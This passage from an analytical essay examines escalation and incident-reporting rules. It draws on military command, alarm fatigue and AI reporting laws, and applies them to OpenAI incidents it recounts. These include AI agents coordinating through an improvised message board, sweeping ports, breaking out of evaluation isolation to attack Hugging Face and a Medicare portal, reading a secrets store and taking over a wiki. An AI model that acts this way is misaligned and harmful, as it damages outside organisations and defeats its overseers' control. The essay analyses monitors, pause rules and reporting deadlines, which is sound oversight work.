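In the Second World War, the British army formed the GHQ Liaison Regiment, known as Phantom, to send reports from the front straight to army headquarters. Its small patrols joined headquarters near the front and had their own radios, so they could sometimes report when the normal links failed. At Arnhem in September 1944, a Phantom patrol got messages out while many of the 1st Airborne Division's own radios weren't working. Field Marshal Montgomery also sent young liaison officers to visit his units and report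 to him in person.

When a report skips levels, the people who might have corrected it don't see it. The Boston controllers' direct calls on 11 September 2001 passed on two true reports and two false ones. A directed telescope can also mislead. The official whom the operations centre sent to the New Orleans Convention Center reportedly counted 1,000 people when there were at least 15,000. An observer whom the boss chose personally may face fewer questions than anyone else, so his mistakes can spread further.

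Commanders who look past their subordinates can also get in their way. Van Creveld describes American company commanders in Vietnam who had to fight while their battalion, brigade and division commanders circled above them in helicopters. Several superiors were then asking the officer on the ground for information when he had the least time to answer. Born's Marine reports from the same war show officers reporting late because they were busy directing the fight.

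In an AI company, the equivalent of the keeper's card is a protected way for staff to reach senior leaders, the board or a regulator. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* asks staff to report conduct that "might" break the company's rules, so they don't need proof. But its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to outsiders and the use of communication channels that the company hasn't approved. A company with valuable secrets has good reasons for both restrictions, but employees need to know in advance which outside routes the law protects, in case they come to think the approved channel has failed.

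California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a company shares them only once a quarter, a report takes about 45 days on average to reach the directors. An OpenAI team saw agents using the improvised message board about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so on that schedule a report filed that day would have had roughly an even chance of reaching the directors in time. A report about the message board probably wouldn't have qualified anyway, because the channel is for catastrophic risks and breaches of the act.

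In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the experts who led the chapter's drafting also recommended an outside route: a dedicated channel at the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, with anonymous messages and time limits for replies. The office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Researchers can use it to report to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This could have helped in May, when a team knew about the message board and the leaders apparently didn't. But everyone on this route works for OpenAI, and Laclau and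 colleagues showed that in any network, extra routes give no protection against a relay who is part of all of them.

OpenAI's written rules also make its choice of a public mailbox for the Medicare report look less odd. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, says it will generally follow the recipient's own procedure and lists security e-mail addresses among its preferred routes. The policy lets OpenAI choose another route at its discretion, but somebody would have had to realise that a break-in by the company's own agent was more than an ordinary software flaw, and then decide to depart from the usual procedure.

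### Letting the person on the spot act

Another way to deal with a slow reporting chain is to make fewer decisions depend on it. Under mission command, which grew out of German military practice in the 19th century, a superior explains what he wants to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how to do it. If the situation changes and they can't reach him, they can depart from the plan as long as they still serve its purpose.

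*Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a report for the research organisation RAND, develops this idea into a theory of what commanders need to hear. A command concept is the commander's vision of an operation, including what the enemy will probably do and which signs would show that the plan is failing. If the concept is sound and everybody understands it, subordinates need few further instructions, and in the ideal case the commander could leave before the battle without affecting the result.

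However good the plan, messages that contradict it must still travel up quickly. Builder and colleagues argue that a commander must at least hear whatever disturbs or refutes his concept, even though he would probably rather hear that all is well. By this standard, a unit can leave news that the attack is on schedule for the next situation report, but it must report before then if the first trench is still in German hands.

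The director could tell the dam keeper in advance that he wants nobody in the valley if the dam fails, that clear seepage is normal, and that muddy seepage that keeps getting faster means the dam may be failing. He could also authorise the keeper to sound a siren if he sees that muddy water. The keeper could then start an evacuation soon after 06:00, and the dead line between the area office and the county would matter much less. The drawback is that the keeper could order an evacuation on his own with only part of the information. He may not know, for example, that the bridge on the escape route is closed.

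Builder and colleagues examined six battles. They regard Admiral Nimitz at Midway and General MacArthur at Inchon as near-ideal examples of a sound concept that the commander expressed fully. Lieutenant Colonel Moore at Ia Drang and General Guderian at Sedan had no clearly expressed concept and relied on doctrine and training instead. The battles are weak evidence for the theory, because Builder and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and wanted only to see whether anything obvious in recent military history refuted it. The theory is also hard to refute, because under it the need for many messages during a battle counts as a sign that the concept was faulty or that subordinates hadn't understood it.

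Builder and colleagues give Operation Market-Garden, which included the fighting at Arnhem, as an example of a bad concept. Montgomery expressed his plan clearly, but according to them it was built around the aircraft that happened to be available, it ignored correct intelligence, and the command system couldn't correct its errors. A shared concept reduces the need for messages even when the concept is wrong. Delegation therefore makes it more important that bad news gets through, because there are fewer routine exchanges in which somebody might notice the mistake.

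The same standard would have covered the port sweep at OpenAI on 27 June. The plan for ExploitGym depended on keeping the agents isolated, so any sign that isolation had failed should have gone to the people in charge, whether or not the run had to stop.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set out rules that combine delegated action with timeouts. A monitoring system checks the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.

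OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company was also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page within a short time. That would cover times when everyone is asleep, which matters because the June and July alerts all came when few people would normally be at work.

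Under the 30-minute rule, a run may continue only if somebody shows that the alert is false, whereas in June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The change affects the outcome only when the evidence is unclear, which it often will be after half an hour. A responder who is fairly sure that a run is harmless would probably have let it continue in June, but would now have to pause it. This fits the very low action threshold for a possible escape.

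The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, so the two time limits would have required OpenAI to pause the evaluation by 13:03, more than four and a half hours before responders began stopping it. That deadline was also before the agents first read the company's store of secrets, at 14:43. However, the rule works only if staff can stop everything quickly, and OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down the last version of the model family. The company says it is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or type of task.

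It is less clear what the rule would have done on 27 June, because "false positive" could mean two things. The alert was true in that a port sweep had taken place, but someone who expects a hacking evaluation to produce port sweeps might call it false because it didn't seem to indicate a problem. If staff can clear an alert by finding an ordinary explanation, the rule could fail in the same way the old practice did. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define a false positive as an alert about something that didn't happen, or that the evaluation's designers had expressly allowed.

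OpenAI's other planned changes partly address this. It is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had appeared by late May. The new protocol will also specify who can approve a restart. This matters because OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July when its incident leaders did not understand what the agents had been doing. But when the company published these plans in August, it described much of the work as unfinished.

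OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach deserves some caution. The company ran the test itself, knowing how the attack had unfolded. It also gave no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that paged staff about every run would have caught the attack too. A better test would be to run the system on thousands of old evaluations, mostly harmless, and have outsiders count both the attacks it caught and the false alarms.

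### What false alarms cost

Even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people on duty if a system monitors enough activity. Suppose a company monitors a million runs a month, of which ten are dangerous, and its monitor catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a month, or one every 43 minutes. If each took 30 minutes to check, one responder would be busy almost 70% of the time, day and night, and only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

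Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms in total, and 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that they checked, 89% were false.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital to measure how fast they responded to alarms. No action was needed for 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward, and the ward figure is about the same as in the invented example. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. That may partly have been good judgement, since a nurse who has just checked a patient has reason to think the next alarm is also harmless, but the alarm sounds the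 same when the patient is in trouble.

False weather warnings can endanger the public. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Other differences between the areas could have contributed to this result, but it supports the main objection to evacuating the valley at a 5% chance of failure.

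A default pause takes effect even if the staff are slow, so it depends less on human attention than a nurse's response does. But tired responders can defeat it by marking alerts as false to keep the experiments running. OpenAI could check for this by having a second team review a sample of cleared alerts and record how often the first team was wrong. A company can also reserve its most disruptive response for its strongest evidence. OpenAI already separates ordinary notifications from pages.

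Needless stops also delay work and can ruin long experiments. In the invented example, 1% of the pages are real, so if an escape does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing for every page about breaks even. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of harmless runs, about 9% of the pages would be real and the same rule would be worthwhile. Whether the 30-minute rule is good therefore depends heavily on how often the monitor flags harmless runs, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

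### When the clock starts

Legal deadlines put pressure on companies to report, but their effect depends on which event they are counted from. If a law gives a company 15 days from the moment it *confirms* an incident, the company has a reason to investigate slowly. A company that takes four weeks to confirm can report almost a month later than one that confirms within a day, and still comply.

The EU code largely avoids this problem. Its time limits depend on the type of incident: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain violations of fundamental rights. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and it is enough for the provider to suspect that the model is reasonably likely to have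 caused the harm.

The first report can also be incomplete. According to the European Commission's text, it must cover matters such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but it doesn't need a root cause analysis. If the company lacks some of the facts, it says so in the report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. These rules let a company pass on its doubts together with its evidence, which is the opposite of uncertainty absorption.

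SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had happened. When the governor signed the act that December, her office said the 72 hours began when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. The earlier wording is safer, because a company can delay making a determination more easily than it can delay learning a fact.

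OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports on past cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for public disclosure. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but larger investigations have no fixed timetable. If the periods start only when staff assign a case to a track, they exclude any time before that.

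Any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The periods would still clearly improve on past practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of the six cases. The most recent was discovered on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and others were discovered on 25 May, 114 days before.

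The cases that most need a deadline may not have one. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the large-investigation track, intended for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties. The victim in such a case may need time to fix a vulnerability before the public hears of it, which is a reason to set a short deadline for telling the victim and a longer one for telling everyone else.

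### A 15-day clock for the Medicare breach

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August and e-mailed Services Australia on 10 September. To show what these clocks would have changed, the table assumes, purely as an exercise, that every clock started on 12 August.

| Rule | Time allowed | Due date | Would the breach legally count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No, not yet in force |
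| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | Doubtful |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
| EU code, serious harm to property or rights | 15 days | 27 August | Probably not |
| OpenAI's minor-investigation track | 12 business days | 28 August | No, the framework came later |

With a 15-day limit, the e-mail would have been 14 days late. If OpenAI had met the limit and Services Australia had taken the same five days to respond, the portal would have gone offline around 1 September instead of 15 September. But if the 15 days had run from confirmation, and OpenAI had confirmed the facts on 9 September, the deadline would have been 24 September and the e-mail would have been two weeks early.

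None of the rules would have clearly applied. SB 53 covers certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase such a risk. An agent that copied health statistics fits none of these. The EU code comes closer because it mentions cyberattacks, but the breach would still have to be "serious", and the victim was in Australia. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in its *EU AI Act* that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some room to decide for themselves.

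Even if a rule had applied, Services Australia might not have learned of the break-in through it. Reports under the EU code go to the AI Office and national authorities in Europe, and those under SB 53 go to officials in California. Neither requires the company to tell the organisation whose server its agent broke into. The regulator would have to pass the warning on before anyone could close the portal.

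When Gallagher's staff read about OpenAI's own periods, one of them suggested finding out whether the Medicare case "fits in those categories", according to Information Age. The case involved a third party, so it may well have belonged in the track with no limit.

### Incidents that fit no category

Reporting laws also miss incidents that cause little measurable harm but show that a company's controls have failed. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the takeover wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

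OpenAI had signed the EU code, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. Without that date, nobody outside can tell how long OpenAI waited. (Fortune attributes the limits of two and 15 days to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. They come from the code; the article itself requires reports "without undue delay".)

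A harm-based category works poorly as an early warning for the same reason that the "low" label did in Australia. As far as anyone has shown, the message board at OpenAI had harmed no outsider in late May, so a law based on harm wouldn't have required a report. The code asks companies to record data on near misses that may be connected with a serious incident, but this helps only once a serious incident has occurred.

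A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident cannot shorten the recognition lag, the time before the company notices it. In one of the six cases that OpenAI published in September, that lag seems to have been much longer than the 54 days in the Medicare case. The Indian Express reports that a model uploaded a file in October 2025 so that it could cite it, and Financial Express reports that what appears to be the same case was discovered on 25 May 2026. That would be a lag of about seven months, and a company could take all that time without missing a deadline. To limit this lag, the EU code requires companies to look for incidents, including in media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to make it easy for outsiders to report them.

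Lower thresholds would bring in more reports, including many that don't matter. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. Four months after the rule took effect, Britain's deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said his office was getting about 500 calls a week, roughly a third of them about breaches that turned out not to need reporting. That share was manageable because the office had staff to take the calls, and it was far lower than on a hospital ward.

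The AI Office would hear from far fewer companies. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have to follow it. But OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by October 2026. Early reports with marked gaps also take work to interpret. The same experts urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to watch for new developments in AI.
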